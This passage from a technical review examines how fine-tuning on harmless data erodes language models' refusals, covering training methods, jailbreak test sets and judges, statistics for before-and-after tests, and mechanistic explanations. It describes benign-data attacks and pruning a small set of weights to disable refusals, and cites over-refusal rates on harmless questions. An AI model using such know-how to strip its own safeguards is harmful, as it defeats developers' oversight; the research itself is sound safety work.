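Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested a wider range of behaviour. They paired published reasoning models with chat models of the same size and grouped them by training method: GRPO-type reinforcement learning, SFT on reasoning traces, or distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one. The headline results look poor for the GRPO models, which refused 15.77 per cent of harmless questions about right and wrong, against 0.52 per cent for chat models. They also gave stereotyped answers to 14.40 per cent of neutral prompts on that topic, against 4.91 per cent for chat models.

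Both GRPO averages depend on one small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B. The individual results, in which lower is better throughout, give a different impression:

| Model | Harmless questions refused (%) | Stereotyped answers (%) | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 0.00 | 16.00 | 11.93 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, GRPO | 46.40 | 43.04 | 23.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, distillation | 49.80 | 39.00 | 23.29 |
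| Qwen3-4B, chat | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8.55 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GRPO | 0.20 | 0.00 | 35.66 |

The distilled model of the same size scored almost the same as DeepScaleR on all three measures, so GRPO probably wasn't what made these two models worse. The 4B model showed hardly any over-refusal or stereotyping with neutral prompts, though stereotyping rose from 0 to 17 per cent when a system prompt encouraged hatred of a particular group.

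The toxicity result is stronger evidence that GRPO weakens safety. When asked to continue offensive text, every GRPO model was more toxic than its chat counterpart, and the Qwen3 model's toxicity score was four times its counterpart's. But the two models in each pair are separate published models, so their training may have differed in more than the GRPO stage.

SFT again did worst on several tests. The SFT models refused 82.73 per cent of the harmless moral questions. Their average toxicity score was 41.93, compared with 31.37 for GRPO. The smallest SFT model refused every moral question, which suggests that some of these "refusals" may be failures to give a usable answer.

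Kini and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far the 1.5B models had moved from the chat model. On the moral questions, it was about 19 for GRPO, 27 for distillation and 410 for SFT. On the toxicity prompts, the values were much closer together, at 346, 357 and 474 respectively. So a GRPO model can drift little on one kind of prompt and far on another. The divergence is summed over whole responses, so long reasoning traces also increase it.

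The study did not test the main question about GRPO, which is whether it makes models more likely to help with a crime. Its test of harmful requests compared chat models only with distilled ones, which scored 20 per cent on safety, against 80 per cent for the chat models.

### Preference tuning on ordinary data

There is no comparable evidence that DPO preserves safety. DPO is usually offline, so it lacks the protection that GRPO seems to get from on-policy training. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless-looking preference data can make a model comply with harmful requests more often, but cautions that other preference methods may behave differently.

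The most direct comparison of methods comes from Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, who trained chat models with LoRA on four subjects. They kept the data and the training settings the same and changed only the loss. Then they tested the models with five kinds of jailbreak. These are the average harmful response rates for Llama 3.1 8B over all amounts of training data, in per cent:

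| Method | School mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the choice of fine-tuning method matters little after short training but a great deal after long training. All methods gave similar results on mathematics with 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded increasingly often against the SFT and DPO models, while the ORPO models remained the most resistant.

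The averages support a weaker conclusion. In engineering, law and cybersecurity, the differences between methods are smaller than the margins of error of nearly two points either way. Even in mathematics, the margins for SFT and ORPO slightly overlap. Training with the KL penalty, which the paper describes as protective, produced the highest average rate of harmful responses in mathematics, clearly above that of SFT. ORPO's resistance also came with lower accuracy in mathematics. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0 per cent of the problems, whereas a variant of SFT solved 73.5 per cent with nearly the same harmful response rate (9.3 per cent compared with 8.7).

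The preference data also included unsafe answers among the rejected ones, so DPO and ORPO trained the model to avoid such answers, while plain SFT did not. This may explain part of ORPO's result. DPO had the same advantage and still did no better than SFT on mathematics, which is a discouraging sign for DPO on ordinary data. The experiment can't show how ORPO would perform when none of the rejected answers are unsafe, as when someone trains a model to prefer a certain tone in customer emails. In the earlier comparison by Janiak and colleagues, ORPO's safety transferred poorly to unfamiliar instructions.

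There is even less evidence on KTO. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) uses it to make a model safer in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, with training data that include unsafe prompts. KTO improved safety, but the KL divergence from the reference model spiked suddenly unless the model had been through SFT first. This calls for caution because a firm with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might well apply KTO directly to a chat model. The experiment doesn't show how training on ratings of harmless answers would affect refusals.

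Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared SFT and preference methods when one party deliberately makes a model unsafe and another tries to repair it. The effects varied widely between methods and between models, and the method that most damaged safety was not the best at restoring it. DPO was generally the most effective at restoring safety, but it somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. One model stayed largely safe despite the attempts to make it unsafe, but further safety training with some methods increased its share of unsafe replies.

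## Measuring safety before and after fine-tuning

Researchers send the same harmful requests to a chat model before and after fine-tuning, label the replies, and compare the two harmful response rates. The result depends on which requests they use, the generation settings, the judge that labels the replies, and chance.

### Keeping the settings equal

Only the weights should differ between the safety tests run before and after fine-tuning. The chat template is easy to get wrong. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *SORRY-Bench* that Llama 2 and Gemma models complied with 7 to 30 per cent more unsafe requests when the template's control tokens were missing, while Llama 3 models hardly changed. A user who tests the starting model with its template and the fine-tuned one without it could mistake the template's effect for safety erosion.

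System prompts have a similar effect. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that Llama 2 70B fully refused 38 per cent of their harmless questions with its original system prompt and 14 per cent without it. Both models should therefore be tested with the finished product's system prompt.

Decoding settings determine how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable ones. In the earlier KL example, training lowered the probability of the token that opens a refusal from 0.9 to 0.6. At temperature 0, the model would still refuse every time, so the test would show no change. At temperature 1, compliance would rise from 10 to 40 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise,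 because it changes the behaviour being measured.

The length limit on replies also needs to be the same before and after fine-tuning. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing this limit could change rates based on refusal phrases by up to 30 per cent, and they set it at 512 tokens.

For models that can reason before answering, the measured loss of safety can depend on whether reasoning is switched on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points with reasoning off, and by 9 points, which was within the noise, with reasoning on. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, lost 19 points after the same training. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and used only 35 harmful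 requests, so the sizes are uncertain. Someone who switches off reasoning to save money should still test the model that way as well.

### Choosing the requests

Older test sets have known weaknesses. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench ask for instructions for making a bomb. Other sets contain questions that no model could answer, or that models answer readily because the topic is legal in many places. Xie and colleagues found that ten earlier datasets covered fraud about three times as often as self-harm.

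These are five common sets:

| Test set | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI (from Qi and colleagues) | 330 in 11 categories | None | GPT-4, with scores from 1 to 5 |
| HarmBench | 400 in text, 110 with images | None | A trained classifier that checks whether the reply carries out the request |
| StrongREJECT | 313 in 6 categories | None | A language model with a rubric, with scores from 0 to 1 |
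| SORRY-Bench | 440 in 44 categories | None | A trained 7-billion-parameter model that labels compliance |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | Human readers, who also mark partial refusals |

Safety test sets measure different things. When Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on SORRY-Bench, most answered its requests for legal advice, but nearly all refused those involving harassment and sexual crimes. An increase in compliance confined to legal advice matters less than the same increase for fraud, so results by category are more useful than a single total. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests ask for copyrighted material and need a separate check. Wording also affects compliance. Mistral 7B complied with 67 per cent of SORRY-Bench's requests when they were phrased as instructions, but 54 per cent when they were phrased as questions.

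XSTest tests for over-refusal with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Without such questions, fine-tuning that makes a model refuse more of everything looks like an improvement in safety. Harmless questions alone can also mislead, because a model that refuses very little will do well on them. The first Mistral 7B chat model refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it also complied with more of the unsafe ones than the other models tested.

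### Why matching phrases misleads

Phrase matching counts a reply as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. It can therefore count a reply as safe when the model apologises and then gives the dangerous details, or as harmful when the model writes nonsense without a stock phrase.

Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with five human readers on 1,361 replies, using a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. Phrase matching scored replies 0.484 too high on average, while their own rubric scored them 0.012 too high. Many of the replies came from jailbreaks, which tend to make a model's answers vague or incoherent, so phrase matching's error is probably smaller for plainly worded requests.

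Their rubric first asks whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is:

score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2

The judge rates how specific and how convincing a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and a program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A reply rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625. Refusals and useless replies both score 0. TamperBench uses StrongREJECT scores. These scores combine willingness with ability, so a model that fine-tuning has made more capable can score higher without refusing any less.

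Xie and colleagues measured judges' agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. Phrase matching scored 37.3, Llama Guard 2 scored 39.0 and GPT-4o scored 78.9. Their own judge scored 81.0, but they had trained it on labelled replies to the same requests. The HarmBench classifier scored only 52.5, but in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) it agreed with human labels on 88.3 per cent of 400 replies from other sources. StrongREJECT's rubric agreed on 89.5 per cent. Kappa and percentage agreement aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a judge that is accurate on one test set won't necessarily be accurate on another.

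A judge's overall accuracy can also hide false alarms. In Mu's comparison, one judge was right 85.5 per cent of the time on a second dataset, which contained no plain refusals, but human readers disagreed with more than a third of its "harmful" labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines 6,442 human-checked replies and finds that such false alarms can make an attack look more successful than it is.

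A judge's errors distort a before-and-after comparison less if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the true harmful response rate rises from 3 to 18 per cent. If the judge catches 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, the measured rates are 7.6 and 20.3 per cent. The measured rise is 12.8 points instead of 15, and a sixfold increase looks less than threefold, but the measurement still shows an increase. If the true rate had not changed, the measured rates would on average be the same. Kaplan relies on this argument. It fails when fine-tuning changes the style of the replies enough to change the judge's error rates.

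### When the judge misreads a fine-tuned model

This happened to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who used TRL to train four chat models on five harmless datasets with four LoRA settings (rank 16 or 64, on either two attention matrices or all linear layers). They ran each of the 80 combinations for five epochs and tested the model after every epoch. Their 1,840 safety questions came from SORRY-Bench (440), the unsafe half of XSTest (200) and two selections from BeaverTails, another collection of unsafe prompts (1,200).

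Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, became more harmful on average. Researchers who stopped training after different numbers of epochs could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

For each model and task with checkable answers, the table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful, in per cent. It uses the version with the highest task accuracy:

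| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes-or-no reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two highest figures, both for multiple-choice science, overstate the loss of safety. These models often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these harmless replies unsafe, probably because they were unlike anything in its training data. Similarly, a model trained on yes-or-no questions replied only "FALSE" when asked for help hiding a killing. Task accuracy did not reveal this change in behaviour, since it had risen from 78 to 87 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and from 86 to 91 per cent for the larger.

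Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies, which is high when another language model, in their case GPT-2, assigns the text a low probability. Reading 20 replies would also have exposed the problem.

The measures disagreed even when the replies were coherent. On models trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard's harmfulness labels and the compliance labels of SORRY-Bench's judge agreed more closely for larger models. For Llama 3.2 1B, between the first and fifth epochs, harmfulness fell while compliance rose. The choice of questions could also reverse a conclusion. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on one of the BeaverTails selections.

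Some papers now report both kinds of measure. *Safety Offset Learning*, for example, reports the share of replies without a detected refusal and an average harm score on a scale from 1 to 5.

### How much chance can change the result

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measures how much safety results vary when only minor details of the experiment change. Fraser and three colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each dataset. They repeated every run with five random seeds, arbitrary numbers that affect details such as the order of the examples. Including the runs on self-generated answers described earlier, they tested 150 trained versions on SORRY-Bench's 440 requests.

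In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs, differing only in seed, complied with between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests, a difference of about 40 replies. Results also varied when a single model was tested repeatedly, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One model responded to a racist request with a reprimand on one attempt and with the racist text on another.

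The Llama models had higher average compliance at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped, so a team with one training run might have found the opposite. For Mistral, temperature made no clear difference. The paper calls its starting models instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions, which rarely refuse requests even before fine-tuning, so it is better evidence about noise than about how much safety a chat model loses.

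The team also scored the toxicity of replies to hate-speech requests. As Llama complied more often during training on Dolly, the average toxicity of its compliant replies changed little, whereas Mistral's became more toxic. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, Llama wrote a harmless remark about the economy, which the judge still counted as compliance.

### Comparing replies in pairs

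Both models answer the same requests, so the comparison should look at each request separately. Let b be the share of requests where the reply changes from safe to harmful, and c the share where it changes from harmful to safe. Requests with the same label both times don't affect the difference, d = b − c. With n independent requests, its standard error is approximately:

SE = √((b + c − d²) / n)

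In the earlier example, a model's harmful replies to 100 requests rose from 3 to 18. If 16 replies became harmful and one became safe, SE is √(0.1475/100), or 3.8 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, d ± 1.96 · SE, is about 7 to 23 points, which is clear evidence of erosion but leaves its size uncertain.

Small changes need many more requests. By Miller's method, a test that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true change of size d, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, needs:

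n = 7.85 · (b + c − d²) / d²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. If 2 per cent of replies become safe by chance, detecting a 10-point rise in the harmful response rate takes about 100 requests, a 5-point rise takes 275 and a 3-point rise takes 603. SORRY-Bench's 440 requests are enough to detect a rise of about 4 points. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

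Rewording the same requests adds less information than it seems to, because a model tends to treat all versions of a request alike. Miller found that ignoring these groups of related requests can make the standard error three times too small. Treating each group as the unit of analysis corrects this, and *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does both paired and grouped calculations. Sampling several replies to each request also reduces noise, but with diminishing returns, because it can't make up for a narrow choice of requests.

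### A test that a small team can run

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a chat model on insurance letters and wants to detect a 3-point rise in harmful replies. SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI together have 770 requests, enough to leave the 603 it needs after removing duplicates. The team adds XSTest's 250 harmless questions and some insurance letters kept out of training. Before looking at any safety results, it chooses which version to release by task performance, as it normally would, and decides how large a rise in harmful replies it would accept.

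The team then runs the starting model twice and the fine-tuned model once, with the product's own template, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting. Kaplan calls the two runs of the starting model a null test. They should differ only by chance, so a clear gap between them points to a fault in the set-up. Labelling is quick, since SORRY-Bench's judge takes about 10 seconds for 440 replies on a high-end graphics processor.

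Suppose no duplicates turn up, and harmful replies rise from 20 to 43 of the 770. Of the 43, 31 are new, while 8 of the original 20 have disappeared. The rise is 3.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 4.6. Only 39 labels changed, so one person can read the replies behind them in an afternoon. That person should also label a random sample of the other replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, to catch errors that affect both models. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a person labelled 185 replies and a judge from another company rescored 250.

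A result of "no significant change" should be reported with the largest rise still consistent with the data. If the measured rise is 0.5 points with a standard error of 1, the 90 per cent interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1, so the team can rule out a rise of more than 2.1 points at the usual 5 per cent level.

These intervals apply to one trained model, which is enough for a team releasing that model. To claim that a training method is safe, a team needs several runs with different seeds, because the spread between runs can exceed the uncertainty from the choice of test requests.

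The team should report the task score and the XSTest refusal rate alongside the harmful response rate, since a model that learned almost nothing from fine-tuning can also keep its refusals.

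## Why refusals are lost

Test results show that a model has stopped refusing, but not why training on harmless text would cause this. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations. More than one could be true, because they concern different things, such as the part of an answer that safety training affects, the path the weights take during training, or the content of the new data. Each suggests a different way to preserve refusals.

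### Safety that depends on the first few tokens

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable". According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, safety training mostly makes such openings more likely and changes little about how the model would continue after a different opening.

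The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its first token. Suppose training cuts that probability from 0.5 to 0.001, but the model still completes the answer 80 per cent of the time once it has produced the first token. The probability of the full harmful answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008. Ordinary safety training does little to change what follows a harmful opening, because people don't write example answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening that the reward could penalise.

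The team tested pretrained models, which had no safety training. When the answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", Llama 2's harmful response rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent and Gemma's from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. The team also found that, on harmful answers, the KL divergence between chat models and their pretrained versions was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

If fine-tuning erodes refusals by changing these openings, keeping the openings stable should preserve refusals. The team tested this with a modified SFT loss that multiplies each token's gradient by a weight:

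w = 2σ( β · log [π_chat(y_t) / π(y_t)] )

π_chat is the starting chat model, and the probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Each token's weight starts at 1, as in ordinary SFT, and shrinks as training makes the token more probable than it was. If a token becomes three times as probable, its weight is 0.2 with β = 2 and 0.95 with β = 0.1. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

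After training on SAMSum, the chat summaries mentioned earlier, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful response rate was 3.2 per cent with this constraint and 23.4 per cent without it. Its summaries were almost as good with the constraint, scoring 50.1 against 51.7 on a measure of word overlap. After training on database queries, the rates were 3.2 and 15.4 per cent. Mathematics training did little damage to safety even without the constraint, which reduced accuracy from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent.

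This is unusually direct evidence, because the team changed the supposed cause and the damage nearly disappeared. But Gemma's safety training was also concentrated on the first tokens, and ordinary SFT on the same three datasets raised its harmful response rate only from 1.8 per cent to between 2.0 and 2.9 per cent. Shallow safety training may make a model vulnerable, but it can't by itself explain which models lose their refusals or which datasets cause the loss.

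Safety training can extend beyond the first few tokens of an answer. The same team trained Llama to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, this model responded harmfully 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent for the original. It also lost less safety when later trained on harmless data, though harmful data could still remove its refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from preference training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses each token averaged 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

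### A small set of sensitive weights

Refusals might also be fragile because they depend on a small part of the network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing but not for general ability. They found that these made up about 3 per cent of the total, which is still about 200 million weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing them raised the harmful response rate from 0 to over 90 per cent, while scores on six general tests changed little.

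Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the sensitive weights during fine-tuning preserves refusals, as this account predicts. It helped only when training changed the model slightly. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. So even if removing certain weights disables refusals, fine-tuning may disable them without changing those weights.

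Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety occupies a separate region. They subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its chat version to find the directions in which post-training had changed the weights most. Then they trained chat models on either mathematics problems or unsafe answers, and measured how much of the resulting weight change lay along those directions. The shares were similar for both kinds of training in all five Llama and Qwen models, whereas they should have differed if the directions were specific to safety.

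Changes along the main directions had more effect than equally large changes elsewhere, but they increased both mathematical ability and harmfulness. The difference could be small. In one comparison with Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness on a five-point scale was 3.66 after changes along the main directions and 3.56 after changes along random ones. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of mathematics data and unsafe answers, then removed the part of the change along the main directions, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together. In some models, training on unsafe answers had more in common with mathematics training than with the post-training that had created the refusals.

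The two studies are compatible because Wei's team excluded weights that matter for general ability, whereas Ponkshe's team looked at the directions of largest change and could have missed a small part specific to safety. But the second study makes it less plausible that a user could find the safety directions by comparing two models and then avoid them.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found no separate region for harmful prompts in the models' internal activity, which they recorded at the last generated token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests they may have missed it because they recorded at that token. The paper inserted the chat template's assistant marker partway through an answer and found that activity at the marker distinguished harmful from harmless content far more clearly than activity at generated tokens, and more clearly still further into the answer. Models can therefore represent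 harm internally while continuing to write a harmful answer.

### A pull back towards the pretrained model

A shallow or concentrated safety mechanism doesn't explain why harmless training would make a model more compliant rather than more cautious. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour because the model learned from far more data in pretraining than in safety training. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

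Their argument treats a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the smaller safety dataset and D₃ a still smaller set of new examples. Adding D₃ makes the model worse at compressing both of the others, but not equally:

(rate of loss on D₂) / (rate of loss on D₁) ∝ |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining data are a thousand times as large as the safety data, further fine-tuning reduces performance on the safety data on the order of a thousand times as fast as performance on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, but the weaker one, which represents the smaller dataset, stretches further.

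The theorem relies on strong simplifications. It treats the model as an ideal compressor of all three datasets together, limits how much of each text the model can capture, and assumes a particular heavy-tailed distribution of texts. In practice, developers train on the datasets one after another, so recent data can have much more influence than their size alone would account for. The size ratio is therefore a poor guide to how fast a real model would lose its refusals.

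Ji and colleagues found in experiments that performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The fast initial drop is also consistent with the earlier SAMSum experiment, where most of the damage came in the first ten steps.

But elasticity is probably not the main cause, because the content of the new data matters a lot. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on Orca and on Dolly had very different effects, and training a model on its own answers did much less damage than training it on a dataset's original answers. Elasticity could still explain which way a model tends to move when the data don't push it elsewhere.

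### Training paths that curve towards sensitive directions

A model has billions of weights, so a random change to them should barely affect a small set of safety directions. With 1,000 such directions among 8 billion, about one eight-millionth of a random change would lie along them, measured by squared length. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why fine-tuning can reach these directions anyway.

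They define sensitivity with Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly small changes in the weights affect a model's probabilities:

F = E[ ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x)ᵀ ]

KL(π_start ‖ π) ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

The average E covers safety prompts and the starting model's answers to them, and Δθ is the change in the weights. The matrix's eigenvectors are its main directions, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the sharpness in that direction. Moving the weights by 0.1 along an eigenvector produces a divergence of about ½ · 100 · 0.1², or 0.5, if the eigenvalue is 100, but only 0.00005 if it is 0.01.

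Springer and colleagues prove that safety declines if three conditions hold:

- *Low-rank sensitivity:* safety depends on a small number of sharp directions.
- *Initial orthogonality:* at the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- *Curvature coupling:* as the weights change, the gradient turns towards those directions.

The proof follows the weights for a short time t. Let g be the initial gradient and H the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Training starts in the direction −g. After time t, the weights have moved by about −t·g, so the gradient has become g − t·H·g. Adding up the movement gives:

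θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t · g + ½ · t² · H · g

The second condition means that the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. The third means that H·g has a component of at least γ there, weighted by sharpness. The drift in those directions therefore grows as ½γt², and the loss of safety is half the square of the drift, or γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time quadruples the drift and multiplies the loss of safety by 16, so a gradual process can look like a sudden collapse. If the gradient pointed into the sensitive directions from the start, the drift would grow as t and the loss of safety as t².

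The proof assumes the starting model is optimal, with probabilities on safety prompts that exactly match what its developers wanted. Under this assumption, any change can only make the model less safe. Real chat models aren't optimal, and several of those described earlier became safer with further training. Springer and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the main results still hold. The proof also covers only the early part of an idealised training run with infinitely small steps.

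They also conclude that defences which keep updates out of the sensitive directions will fail, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this. A defence that removed each update's component along those directions, not just the first update's, would also remove the drift the theorem describes. It would fail only if the sensitive directions moved during training, and the proof treats that movement as a small correction.

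The experiments support the first condition. On 100 safe answers, a few directions accounted for most of the Fisher information. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found the same in other models, though general knowledge was also concentrated in a few directions. By one estimate, safety depended on 8 main directions and science questions on 11.

Springer and colleagues also calculated an overlap score, which combines a model's actual weight changes with the Fisher information. In two small models they fully fine-tuned, harmful or flawed data generally produced higher scores than ordinary data. One set of damaging Alpaca examples was an exception, and the score did not work for LoRA. The score requires the weight changes from a finished run, so users can't get a warning from it before training. It also doesn't show whether the weights curved into the sensitive directions or moved there directly.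 The team found that curvature coupling, the central condition, required too much computation to calculate.

LoRA training caused no measurable loss of safety in Llama 3.2 3B. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's average harm score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on either chat summaries or school mathematics. Full fine-tuning on the same data raised the score to 1.77 for chat summaries and 1.38 for mathematics.

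The Dolly experiment by Wang and colleagues partly tests the predicted timing. Qwen3-8B's safety score declined slowly and then collapsed, which resembles a t⁴ curve. But the weights moved fastest at the start, whereas curvature should produce a slow drift that accelerates. The team measured this movement along a "danger" direction, from the starting model to a version trained on unsafe answers. That direction may differ from the sensitive directions in the theorem, so the result doesn't refute the theorem. The result fits better with a model whose safety withstands a certain amount of change and then fails.

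### A change near the output

According to *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but the last layers of the network no longer turn that recognition into a refusal.

In the paper's most striking result, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 0 to 85.7 per cent. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that the researchers had first trained on 256 extra safety examples. The same fine-tuning raised the rate from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent in the chat model as Meta released it, from 0 to 59.6 per cent in a version with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent in the released Qwen2.5 7B. These increases are much larger than those that He's team and Guan's team found with 100 random examples, probably in part because the training was more aggressive. With LoRA, the released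 Llama model's rate after 100 examples was only 2.4 per cent.

Besides becoming less safe, the models did worse on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. The released Llama model's score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, which removed almost a third of its advantage over the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen's score fell less, from 74.3 to 69.7 per cent.

The team made three measurements inside the model to find the source of the change. The first was sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information in each part of the network. Extra safety training had reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold when measured on refusals and 1.2-fold in a comparison using science questions.

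These figures may be a result of the loss of refusals rather than an explanation for it. The team calculated sharpness from the gradients of fixed refusal texts, which grow automatically as the texts become less probable. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.9, its gradient at the output grows tenfold, and the square of that gradient, which enters the Fisher information, grows a hundredfold. The reported hundredfold reduction has a similar explanation, since the team measured it on prompts from the safety training data, where refusals had become highly probable.

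The second measurement used a logit lens, which converts the internal state at an earlier layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer, showing which words score highest at each stage. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher. The model still had a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to comply was now stronger.

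A logit lens doesn't change a model's computation, so the team also used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another while both process the same prompt. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. Copying in the other direction reversed the safe model's preference. This result was almost guaranteed, because very little computation follows the final layer and copying its state also copies most of the next-token prediction. Copying states from earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative and suggests that late layers matter. However, the team replaced the state at only one position, so the other positions may have undone some of the changes made at earlier layers.

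To show further that the underlying knowledge survives, the team made the fine-tuned models begin their responses with a refusal. The harmful response rate fell from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the version with 256. A few safety examples also restored refusals. But the experiments on shallow safety showed that pretrained models respond to a refusal opening in much the same way, so a model can complete a refusal it has already begun without having kept anything from its safety training.

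The team also argues that conflict between the new examples and safety is not the main cause, because random and low-conflict examples did similar damage. The results only partly support this. In the model with 256 extra safety examples, 100 random examples raised the rate to 83.0 per cent, while 100 low-conflict examples raised it to 54.2 or 61.8 per cent, depending on which of two gradient-based methods selected them. In one of the six comparisons, low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones. A large loss of safety therefore doesn't require conflict, but conflict often makes the loss worse.

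### Compliance learned from harmless prompts

Chat models refuse some harmless prompts. *Safety Offset Learning* suggests that fine-tuning data that train a model to answer these prompts may also make it refuse less in general and start answering harmful requests.

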